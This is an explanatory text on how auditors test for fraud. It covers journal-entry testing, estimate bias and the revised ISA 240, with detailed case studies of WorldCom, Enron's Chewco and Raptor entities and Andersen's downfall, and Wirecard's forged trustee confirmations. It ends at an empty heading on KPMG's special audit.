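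The IAASB also tells auditors to vary their procedures unpredictably, because employees who know the usual routine can more easily hide a fraud. Andersen lost this advantage in August 2001, when WorldCom's managers saw its audit plan in advance.

### Reviewing estimates for bias

A manager can also change profit by changing an estimate, which may leave no false document for an auditor to find. The auditor therefore compares last year's estimates with what later happened. Suppose a company expected to lose €3 million on unpaid bills in each of the past three years and lost €5 million each time. One low estimate might be bad luck, but three in a row suggest that managers prefer low estimates. The auditor uses this review to judge this year's figure, and the PCAOB says it should not call into question judgments the auditor reasonably made a year earlier.

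The auditor must also look at the estimates together if there are signs of bias. Suppose the reasonable range is €3–5 million for unpaid bills, €6–9 million for warranty repairs and €10–14 million for lawsuits. A manager who always chooses the lowest figure will report €4.5 million more profit than one who chooses the midpoints. Each estimate is defensible, but the combined difference exceeds the €4 million materiality threshold in the earlier example.

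This review might catch manipulation like WorldCom's accrual releases in 1999 and 2000. Managers released some accruals without any apparent analysis of whether the company still needed them. They saved others for bad quarters, and they reduced line costs with accruals that had been set up for unrelated expenses. A comparison over several quarters might have shown that managers tended to release accruals just after a quarter ended, when they knew how far they were from their targets.

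A manager might try to escape detection in the review by setting aside too much in good years, which looks like caution, and releasing the excess later. Mixing high and low estimates would also make a pattern harder to see. The review always comes after the event, and it helps little with estimates whose outcome will not be known for a decade, such as the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. The IAASB acknowledges that even when an estimate turns out to be wrong, auditors find it difficult to tell fraud from honest error.

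### Examining unusual transactions

The third test concerns large transactions that fall outside a company's normal business or look unusual for some other reason. The auditor reads the contract, checks who approved it, finds out whether the other party can afford to pay, and then asks why the company made the deal. Warning signs include needless complexity, a buyer with links to management, and a sale that the company reverses soon after the end of the year. Another is that managers seem more interested in how to account for the deal than in what the company gains from it.

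In the earlier building example, the auditor might discover that the friend's company has no money of its own, or that similar buildings nearby sell for half the price. But the finance director could choose a buyer with no visible connection, obtain the board's approval and never write down the promise to buy the building back. The PCAOB accepts that an auditor may not discover a private side agreement. If the buyer and several employees are part of the scheme, they can give the auditor the same false explanation.

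Sullivan could have the ledger changed directly, so he did not need a deal of this kind. But his defense of the line-cost entries shows how persuasive a business explanation can be. He told the board that WorldCom had leased network capacity for future customers and should record the cost when those customers began to pay. Some directors without accounting training found this reasonable. KPMG rejected it, and his two-page paper defending it contained no calculations to justify the amounts.

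### From SAS 99 to ISA 240 (Revised)

Andersen audited WorldCom's 2001 accounts before these rules existed in their present form. In 2002 the AICPA issued *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99* (SAS 99), which required the three tests in US audits of periods beginning on or after December 15 of that year. The PCAOB later took over the standard for listed companies and renumbered it AS 2401. In 2010 it moved much of the guidance on assessing fraud risk into other standards, and in 2014 it expanded the test of unusual transactions. The instructions for testing journal entries have changed little.

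The IAASB's international standard, ISA 240, has long required the same three tests. All 16 members of the board voted for a revised version in March 2025, and the board issued it that July. The revised version applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so a company whose financial year starts in January will normally have its first audit under it for 2027.

The IAASB's fact sheet on the revision, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, uses the phrase "fraud lens" to describe how auditors must now assess risk. They already had to assess what might go wrong in a company's accounts, and they must now also ask at each stage how someone could cause it deliberately. For example, they must find out how any whistleblower program works and how managers respond to allegations. WorldCom's policy told employees to report unethical instructions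 to their manager, human resources or the legal department. But its property accountants felt they had nowhere to complain, because their superiors were requesting or making the entries and the internal auditors reported to Sullivan. An auditor who asked about the policy might have noticed this.

The revision also explicitly requires evidence that the list of journal entries is complete. In a group of companies, this requirement applies only to the parts where the auditor does further testing. A dishonest manager might therefore prefer to put false entries in a subsidiary that the auditor considers low-risk.

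**Suspected fraud.** The auditor must now treat any allegation of fraud they learn of as suspected fraud and find out enough about it to judge its effect on the audit. This includes questioning managers, ordinarily at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, and assessing any investigation by the company. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the partner in charge must then decide whether the audit needs more work.

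Reporting a suspicion one level up may not be enough. Sullivan's superior was the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. Sullivan later said Ebbers had known about the transfers, though Beresford and colleagues had no direct evidence of this in 2003. When auditors suspect managers, they must also tell the directors who supervise those managers, unless the law forbids it. Before finishing any audit, auditors must consider whether they have enough evidence about the risk of fraud. The IAASB had left this requirement out of its draft but added it after receiving comments.

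**Reporting.** An audit report on a listed company has a section on "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in the audit. Auditors must now consider fraud risks for this section and clearly label any they include as relating to fraud. The IAASB expects that auditors of listed companies will rarely have no fraud-related matters to report. It dropped a proposal to make auditors state when they had none, partly because readers might think such a statement offered more than reasonable assurance. The Netherlands already requires auditors to report on fraud, and some auditors there have used standard wording that tells readers little about the company.

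Accounting firms and regulators disagreed sharply about when auditors may accept documents as genuine. The IAASB deleted a sentence from ISA 240 that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Firms feared the deletion would seem to expand their duties, while regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from ISA 200 too. The board kept it there for the time being and left the question to another project. Auditors must still investigate doubtful documents but need not design procedures to look for forgeries, so the deletion probably changes the standard's tone more than auditors' work.

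The definition of fraud is unchanged. Managers and directors still have the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, and auditors still aim for reasonable assurance, despite the inherent limitations of an audit. The IAASB declined to require a "suspicious mindset" because it wanted to keep audits distinct from forensic investigations. It also rejected a minority of commenters' argument that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud, because reasonable assurance covers fraud as well as error.

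### What US inspectors still find

Some auditors still do the journal-entry test badly, more than twenty years after SAS 99. PCAOB staff report in *Audit Focus* (2025) that they continue to find "a large number of deficiencies". Their examples come from inspections of firms that audit smaller listed companies.

Some auditors had not learned how the company recorded its entries or what controls it had over them. Others had not checked that the list of entries was complete, so a manager could have hidden a false entry by leaving it off. Some did not select entries that would address the risk of fraud, or could not justify the criteria they used.

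Inspectors also found that some auditors identified suspicious entries but, without an adequate reason, tested only some or none of them. If an auditor flags 200 entries and examines 20, the results provide little evidence about the other 180, because the auditor flagged each one for being unusual and a single false entry could be material.

The PCAOB's staff do not say what share of audits had these problems. A deficient test means that the auditor had less evidence than the opinion required, not necessarily that the company's accounts were wrong. Some firms now make the partner in charge and a second reviewer check the work. Others use software to select entries and require the audit team to consult colleagues if it leaves any of them untested.

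## Enron and the rules made after it

Enron, a Houston energy company, grew quickly in the 1990s by buying stakes in power plants, pipelines and young technology companies. These investments cost a great deal upfront and brought in little cash for years. Enron already had heavy debts, and its energy-trading business depended on a good credit rating, so its managers looked for ways to raise money without reporting more debt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

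Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Its board had asked three directors to investigate, and their *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually called the Powers Report, describes what happened. The directors could not compel anyone to testify. Several central figures declined to answer most questions, and Andersen showed the directors only some of its working papers.

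### How Chewco failed the 3% test

Many of Enron's deals used a special-purpose entity (SPE), a separate company or partnership set up for one narrow purpose. The accounting rules of the time let Enron leave an SPE's debts out of its own accounts if an owner independent of Enron controlled the SPE and invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the SPE's assets. The investment had to stay at risk throughout the deal, so money guaranteed against loss did not count. For an SPE with $400 million of assets, the independent owner had to risk $12 million, and the SPE could borrow the other $388 million.

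In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not have to report JEDI's debt as its own. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership and agreed to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Enron then needed a new independent partner to keep JEDI's debt out of its accounts.

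The new partner was an SPE called Chewco, after the *Star Wars* character Chewbacca. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed it. Enron and Kopper could not find outside investors, so they put together the money from other sources:

- Barclays, a British bank, lent Chewco $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI itself advanced $132 million.
- Chewco's owners supplied $11.5 million, about 3% of the total, as the required investment.

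Kopper provided only about $125,000 of that $11.5 million. Barclays lent the rest to two shell companies that owned most of Chewco. The documents referred to "yield" instead of interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment. Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also demanded a $6.6 million cash deposit as security, and JEDI paid it. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital, even counting Kopper's own money.

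Chewco therefore failed the test, which meant JEDI failed too. Enron should have included both in its accounts from November 1997, which would have added $711 million to its reported debt that year. Another $6.6 million from a genuine outside investor would have met the 3% requirement, so Enron had a strong incentive to meet it. The investigators could not tell whether the cause was carelessness or self-interest. When Enron bought out Chewco in 2001, Kopper and his domestic partner received more than $10 million on their $125,000 investment.

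### How the Raptors hedged Enron with its own shares

Enron had to revalue many of its stakes in other companies every quarter and record the change as a profit or loss. By late 1999 it had recorded large gains and wanted to protect them. Companies usually do this with a hedge, a contract in which an outsider agrees, for a fee, to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge, so its accountants worked with Andersen to design four SPEs, known as the Raptors, to take the outsider's role in the hedges.

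The outside money came from LJM2, a partnership that Fastow managed and partly owned while he was still Enron's chief financial officer. Enron's board knew about this conflict of interest and approved it. In the first Raptor, LJM2 invested $30 million. Enron contributed a $50 million promissory note, plus shares and rights to shares with a market value of about $537 million. In return, the Raptor gave Enron a note for $400 million. Its capacity to absorb losses was therefore:

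$537 million + $50 million + $30 million − $400 million = $217 million

Most of this cushion existed because Enron had priced the shares 35% below their market price, on the grounds that the Raptor could not sell or hedge them for three years. Enron later agreed to protect the Raptor against a fall in the shares' price, which removed part of the reason for the discount.

Suppose the hedged investments lost $150 million. The Raptor would owe Enron that amount, and Enron would record it as a gain that canceled the loss. But the Raptor would have to pay mainly with Enron's own shares. If Enron's share price also fell by 20%, those shares would lose about $107 million in value and the cushion would shrink to $110 million, too little to pay the debt. The hedge worked only while Enron's share price held up, and in economic terms Enron still bore the loss.

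LJM2 took little risk either. Under an unwritten understanding, the Raptor would not sign any hedges until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron supplied the money by paying the Raptor $41 million for an option that would pay off only if Enron's own shares fell. LJM2 recovered the $30 million it had invested and made an $11 million profit before the hedging began, though on paper its investment was still in place.

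Enron and Fastow dated all the first Raptor's hedges August 3, 2000, although they did not finalize many of them until mid-September. On August 3, shares in Avici Systems, one of the hedged companies, reached a record $162.50. They had fallen to $95 by the end of September, and the earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses. The investigators found no direct evidence of why that date was chosen. With a single date, Enron also had to calculate the 3% test only once.

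From July 2000 to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax profits of about $1.5 billion, not counting the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000, the Raptors turned a loss of $176 million into a profit of $286 million.

By March 2001 both Enron's shares and the hedged investments had fallen, and the Raptors were $504 million short of what they owed. Enron gave them more rights to its own shares and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million. It closed the Raptors in September. On October 16 it announced an after-tax charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, the value left for shareholders after debts. About $1 billion of that reduction corrected Enron's separate mistake of counting the Raptors' promises to pay for its shares as an increase in equity.

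### The restatement

On November 8, 2001, Enron announced that it would also correct its accounts back to 1997. This restatement mainly concerned Chewco, JEDI, and an SPE connected to LJM1, an earlier Fastow partnership. That SPE had also failed the 3% test.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Reduction as share of income | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | 27% | $711 million |
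| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | 19% | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | 28% | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | 10% | $628 million |

The reductions in income total $508 million, of which $405 million comes from Chewco and JEDI. The debt figures are year-end balances, so they should not be added together. The table excludes most of the profit from the Raptors because Enron accounted for the Raptors through the October charge.

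### What Andersen missed and what it accepted

Andersen billed Enron $80,000 for its 1997 review of Chewco. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that the firm had known about the $11.4 million from a large bank but not about the cash deposit that secured it. When Enron showed Andersen the documents that autumn, the firm agreed that Chewco had failed the test and warned Enron of "possible illegal acts". Andersen's working papers show that in 1997 it had traced payments from the JEDI distribution that funded the deposit. The investigators could not determine whether a careful auditor would have found the deposit by tracing those payments.

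Enron may have hidden other facts too. There is some evidence that its employees secretly promised to protect Fastow's partnerships against losses on three assets that Enron claimed to have sold to them. When Enron bought out Chewco, someone may have chosen the vague term "breakage costs" for one payment to avoid drawing Andersen's attention.

Andersen knew much more about the Raptors. Its accountants advised Enron on designing, restructuring and closing them, for about $1.3 million. Powers and colleagues conclude that the accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features. The accountants also knew that Enron had valued shares in New Power at $10.75 for the third Raptor, days before a public offering expected to price them at $18 to $20. They agreed to $10.75 because it came from the last actual sale.

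Some people at Andersen had doubts. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so, noting that its fees might one day reach $100 million a year. An internal email from that month suggests concern about how Enron described its dealings with Fastow's partnerships. A week later, Andersen's lead partner on the audit told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the required disclosures and would give an unqualified opinion.

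The audit team also overruled, or misreported, its own specialists. In December 2000 Enron wanted to avoid a loss by letting the stronger Raptors guarantee the weaker ones for 45 days. The team wrote in a memo that month that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. According to an amended version dated October 12, 2001, those partners had advised that the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. Carl Bass, a specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from work on the company.

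Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, a total of $1 million a week. Fees this large gave the partners who managed the account a strong reason to find Enron's accounting acceptable, though they do not prove that Andersen sold its opinion.

### Andersen's defense

Andersen (2002) responded to the Powers Report in a public statement, admitting one error of judgment about an SPE and saying Enron had withheld critical information about another partnership. It blamed the collapse on risky business decisions that Enron's board had approved, including funding the partnerships with Enron's shares. It also accused the investigators of shifting blame away from Enron's leaders, and said it had offered to make its staff available to them.

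Andersen had reason to question the investigators' independence. One of the three, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee, which recommended two of the Raptors. He took no part in the report's judgments on the board, but he did join in those on Andersen. The other two criticized the board severely. They found that its finance committee had information strongly suggesting that the first Raptor was not a true hedge. At that meeting, Enron's corporate secretary wrote in her notes: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." (P&L means profit and loss.)

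Andersen's defense is fairly strong on Chewco, where someone seems to have kept a decisive fact from the auditor, but weak on the Raptors. Andersen wrote that its audit followed professional standards but did not explain why it had accepted hedges that Enron funded itself.

Better access would probably have exposed Chewco, since a single letter about the $6.6 million deposit settled the question. It would have done little about the Raptors, because Andersen already knew how they worked. With the Raptors, Andersen needed better judgment and enough independence to refuse a valuable client. The Raptors also had a larger effect on profit, adding about $1.1 billion before tax in 15 months, while Chewco and JEDI inflated net income by $405 million over four years.

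### The shredding and the trial

Enron announced on October 22, 2001, that the SEC had asked for information about Fastow's partnerships. The next day David Duncan, Andersen's lead partner on the audit, told his team to follow the firm's document policy, which required staff to destroy papers they did not need for the final audit file. Staff kept shredding documents until the SEC sent Andersen a subpoena on November 8. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, officials at the firm reminded staff to follow the policy even though they knew an investigation was imminent and the SEC would want the documents.

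Federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The verdict may have had a narrower basis than the shredding suggests. According to NACDL's *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States*, a case summary from a defense lawyers' association that supported the firm, the conviction depended entirely on one in-house lawyer's edits to a single memo.

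The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction on May 31, 2005. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the trial judge had not properly instructed jurors that they must find Andersen knew it was doing wrong. *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the court's remark that it was "striking how little culpability the instructions required". The court did not find Andersen innocent or rule on the quality of its audits, and prosecutors chose not to try the firm again.

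By then the firm had almost disappeared. Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that the firm lost its clients after the indictment and shrank from 28,000 US employees to a skeleton crew. Thousands of people who had never worked on Enron had to find other jobs, and companies had one fewer large audit firm to choose from.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley tried to fix

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom announced its own false accounting.

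**An outside regulator.** Before the act, the accounting profession wrote its own audit standards, and large firms reviewed one another. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen in late 2001, with extra attention to Andersen's Houston office, but did not examine the Enron audits. The act created the PCAOB to take over both tasks and to punish violations. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and visit the largest firms every year. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on money from the firms it inspects.

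**Limits on consulting.** An auditor may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or do its internal audit, among other services. Congress wanted to stop auditors from checking their own work and depending on consulting fees. The ban would have reduced Andersen's $27 million of other fees but not its $25 million audit fee. Auditors may still advise a client on how the rules apply to a planned transaction, which can be hard to separate from helping to design it. The act also requires the lead partner to hand over the audit after five years, so that a new person looks at old decisions.

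The act also required audit committees to hire the auditor, which was meant to stop executives from dismissing an auditor who upset them. This requirement led to the SEC's 2003 rule on audit committees. Auditors must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with management, and which treatment they themselves prefer. Enron's audit committee might have acted if it had heard the Chicago partners' objection. However, the directors on Enron's finance committee had been warned about the first Raptor and recommended it anyway.

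**Signed certifications.** The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report presents the company's finances fairly, and that they have told the auditor about any fraud by managers or by others with an important role in internal control. Signing makes it harder for executives to claim that the accounts were someone else's job. Jeffrey Skilling, who ran Enron for part of 2001, told the investigators that he had little involvement in restructuring the Raptors. But a dishonest executive can still sign. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

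**Misleading an auditor.** SEC rules already barred executives from lying to auditors. The act extended the ban to coercing or manipulating auditors, and to anyone acting under an executive's direction. It would now clearly cover an employee who deliberately hid the Chewco deposit on Fastow's orders. The ban can be enforced only if someone later discovers the deception, though the threat of punishment may discourage people from taking part.

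**Keeping documents.** Congress also made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. Hasnas argues in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that these changes had superseded the law at issue in that case before the Supreme Court interpreted it. Auditors must now keep their working papers for seven years.

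### Section 404 and override by top managers

Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion, and later changes exempted many young or low-revenue companies.

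Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor looks for any "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. One material weakness is enough for the auditor to conclude that internal control is not effective, even if the accounts are correct.

The auditor must consider whether the company has controls that address override, such as supervision by the audit committee and checks on late journal entries, unusual transactions and deals with related parties. Fraud of any size by senior managers is a sign of a material weakness. A favorable opinion means that the auditor found suitable controls that appeared to be working on the last day of the financial year. A manager may still have overridden them, or may do so later. The auditor also states in the opinion that internal control may fail to prevent or detect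 misstatements.

Enron's records suggest that such an audit could have found that the control over deals with Fastow's partnerships was not working. The board had ordered the chief accounting officer and chief risk officer to approve every such deal, and later required Skilling's approval too. On the first Raptor, the two officers signed the approval form weeks after the deal had closed, and Skilling's line was blank. They signed the form for another Raptor about six months late. For the third Raptor, the investigators found no form.

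Even under Section 404, Andersen might still have approved the Raptors' accounting. It believed, or persuaded itself, that the hedges were acceptable, and an auditor who agrees with a company's accounting sees no misstatement to trace back to a faulty control. Section 404 is more useful for catching missing approvals or undocumented entries than bad judgments that the auditor shares.

### Whether the reforms worked

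*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014) reviewed about 120 papers on the act. It found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but there was only weak evidence that the act was the cause. Many rules changed at once, just after two huge scandals and a stock-market crash, so researchers have difficulty separating their effects.

Some studies avoid this problem by comparing companies that a rule covered with similar companies that it did not. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used an exemption that let companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares delay compliance. Section 404 made reported earnings more cautious, but it was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, including auditors in countries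 whose governments kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses and warned more often that a client might not survive. This is some of the better evidence that outside inspection changes how auditors behave, though countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

The case for banning consulting was less settled than it seemed after Enron. Two studies from 2002 used newly published data on fees and reached different conclusions. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulating earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who were paid more for other services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. The ban may still be worth having, because an auditor who helped to design a transaction is badly placed to judge it, whatever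 the average effect of fees.

Managers also adapted to the new rules. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after 2002. Instead, they made more business decisions aimed at changing reported profit, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can harm a company, but an auditor usually has no grounds to object if the accounts report them correctly.

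The most direct test of section 404, Rice and Weber's *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), is less encouraging. Among companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, only a minority had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. Companies and auditors often identified the faulty control only after finding the misstatement, when a warning was of little use to investors.

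### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB has survived, but with a new board and less money. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved its work into the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The SEC already appoints the PCAOB's five board members and approves its budget and standards. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, it has also been able to dismiss members without showing misconduct.

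Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* that SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC filled four of the board's five seats and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, to lead it. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*, the board's 2026 budget is $362 million, 9% lower than the year before, with cuts of $6 million to inspections and $4 million to enforcement.

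The new board has reorganized much of the staff. In August it planned to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it divided its enforcement staff into five units. Three cover global audit networks, firms outside those networks and international cases, and the other two are called "strategic risk" and "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The board has kept some of its predecessors' work, including QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms must manage the quality of their own audits, which takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

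Logothetis's first priority is to change inspections. He wants inspectors to use each firm's assessment of which clients and accounts are risky, which he says could let them examine more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This might have worked well at Andersen, whose partners had discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. But a firm that knows inspectors will read its assessments has a reason to write them more carefully or leave out its worst doubts.

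## Wirecard, forged confirmations and the rules made after it

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, filed for insolvency in June 2020, three days after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor was EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. In earlier years, EY had asked outsiders to confirm much of the money, and they had replied with letters that falsely confirmed it.

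### Why auditors prefer an outsider's word

A dishonest finance director may be able to change the company's ledger without help, but needs an accomplice or a good forgery to falsify the bank's answer to the auditor, because a bank normally gains nothing by helping a customer's managers exaggerate.

The auditor loses this advantage if the company can misdirect or intercept the request. The reply is also weak evidence if the sender does not hold the money, because the auditor then has only the sender's word that somebody else does.

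Forgers were exploiting these weaknesses long before Wirecard. The president of McKesson & Robbins, a US drug company, was Philip Musica, who had two earlier convictions for fraud and was using the name F. Donald Coster. He and three brothers, who also used false names, invented a trade in crude drugs supposedly stored in Canada. One brother ran an office that produced paperwork for a sham trading firm, W. W. Smith & Company. About $19 million of the $87 million in assets that McKesson reported for 1937 was fictitious.

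The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., compared the company's papers with one another and found that they agreed. They did not visit the warehouses or write to the customers, which the profession's rules did not yet require. McKesson's treasurer exposed the fraud in 1938, after learning that credit reports on W. W. Smith were forgeries. The next year, US accountants made it standard practice to observe a company's inventory and confirm debts with its customers. Visiting the warehouses would have been the better test at McKesson, since a letter to W. W. Smith would have reached Musica's brother.

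Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, used a cruder method. It claimed that Bonlat, its Cayman Islands subsidiary, had €3.95 billion at Bank of America. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian firm, had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. In December 2003 the bank announced that the account did not exist. People at Parmalat had forged the letter with a scanned copy of the bank's logo, and the auditor had reportedly sent its confirmation request through Parmalat's mail. If the auditor had sent the request directly to the bank and waited for a reply, it would probably have discovered the fraud.

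### Wirecard's third-party business

Wirecard processed card payments for online shops. In countries where it had no license, it claimed to work through partner companies that had one. The three most important were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Each partner supposedly processed payments for merchants Wirecard had referred to it and owed Wirecard a commission.

Wirecard said much of this commission went into escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money until agreed conditions are met. The money was supposedly security in case a merchant went out of business and the partner had to refund the merchant's customers.

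The arrangement made invented sales easier to hide. Suppose a company invents €100 million of commission. Its profit rises by €100 million, so its ledger must also show €100 million of new assets. If it records an unpaid bill, the auditor will eventually ask why the partner has not paid. If it records cash in its own bank account, the bank's records will not match. But if it claims that a trustee in another country holds the money, it can treat the bill as paid although nothing has reached its own bank.

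Wirecard also counted the escrow money as cash. Schirp & Partner, a law firm that represents investors, argues that Wirecard should have listed it under "other assets". Total assets would have been the same, but investors would have seen that Wirecard had much less money it could freely spend.

### The trustee's letters

From 2016 to 2018 the supposed trustee was Citadelle, a small Singapore firm that did accounting and secretarial work for other companies. Alkhatib describes the firm's dealings with EY in *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026), a report on the trial of Citadelle's director, R. Shanmugaratnam.

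On February 23, 2016, Shanmugaratnam received a request from EY to confirm every balance that Citadelle held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. In March, Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, sent him draft wording for the reply. Shanmugaratnam copied it into three letters on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed them to EY on March 29. EY's German firm acknowledged them the same day. The letters listed three accounts with balances ranging from €30 million to more than €66 million, but Citadelle held none of this money.

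EY had therefore done part of what the textbooks recommend. Its request went to an outside firm, and the reply came back without passing through Wirecard. But Marsalek had written it, and EY could not have told this from the email. Later that spring another Wirecard manager, Oliver Bellenhaus, asked for letters about balances at the end of March. Shanmugaratnam sent those to Bellenhaus instead of to an auditor.

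According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, for a total of over €1.1 billion. The letters covered three financial years, so the total may count some of the supposed money more than once. The court found that he meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or their auditors, and that he did it to keep his business with Marsalek, Bellenhaus and James O'Sullivan, a British businessman. In January 2026 it sentenced Shanmugaratnam to 10 years in prison and O'Sullivan, who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half. Both said they would appeal.

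A careless outsider can be as useful to a fraud as one who joins it. The director of a second Singapore firm, Strategic, also helped Shanmugaratnam by signing seven letters about money that Strategic did not have, without checking its bank balance or asking what the letters were for. He was jailed for four weeks, according to the police's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024).

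EY's more serious failure was to rely on the trustee without checking with the bank. A trustee who holds €66 million normally keeps it in a bank, which can confirm whether it is there. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for the 2016 to 2018 audits EY had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the accounts, to confirm the balances. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Although the trustee was an outsider, Wirecard's managers had chosen and paid the trustee. A request to OCBC would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier.

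Other auditors also approved the accounts of parts of the group. A small Irish firm audited Wirecard UK & Ireland, a Dublin subsidiary that recorded much of the third-party revenue. *Public Notice Tony Kelly* (2023), from Ireland's audit regulator IAASA, records that Kelly, a partner at the firm, signed unqualified opinions for 2016 and 2017. He admitted breaking the rules, and his penalty included a fine of €19,500.

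### The warnings

The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In February 2016, short sellers published a report under the name Zatarra accusing Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. Wirecard dismissed the accusations as attempts to manipulate its share price. This defense was plausible because short sellers profit when a share price falls, which gives them a motive to exaggerate.

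In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer at Wirecard's Singapore office, helped investigate colleagues suspected of faking contracts. He left the company that year, and documents he had taken reached the Financial Times, which published its first article on the Singapore accounts on January 30, 2019. The next month BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists, which prosecutors later dropped.

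The newspaper's next articles were about the partner companies. An internal spreadsheet attributed 95% of Wirecard's 2016 profit before interest, tax and depreciation, or €290 million, to the three main partners. More than half came from the partner in Dubai, although it handled only a small share of the payments.

| 2016 | Payments processed | Profit | Profit per €100 processed |
|---|---|---|---|
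| Dubai partner | €4.2 billion | €173 million | €4.12 |
| Rest of Wirecard | about €58 billion | about €132 million | about €0.23 |

The second row follows from the newspaper's totals. If the figures were right, Wirecard earned about 18 times as much on each payment that another company processed for it as on the rest of its business. An auditor could have made this comparison without leaving the office. It would have shown which part of the business needed the strongest evidence, though it would not have proved fraud, because risky merchants pay higher fees.

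The journalists also tried to contact 34 of the Dubai partner's supposed customers and found reasons to doubt many of them. A whistleblower told them that the revenue recorded in Dubai never passed through the subsidiary's bank accounts. On December 9, 2019, six months before the collapse, the newspaper brought the trustee accounts under public suspicion. It reported that Wirecard's documents listed €334 million in "trustee accounts" in March 2017, when the company reported €1.45 billion in cash.

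EY responded to the Singapore allegations by carrying out what it called extended procedures for its 2018 audit. It then gave an unqualified opinion in April 2019.

### KPMG's special audit

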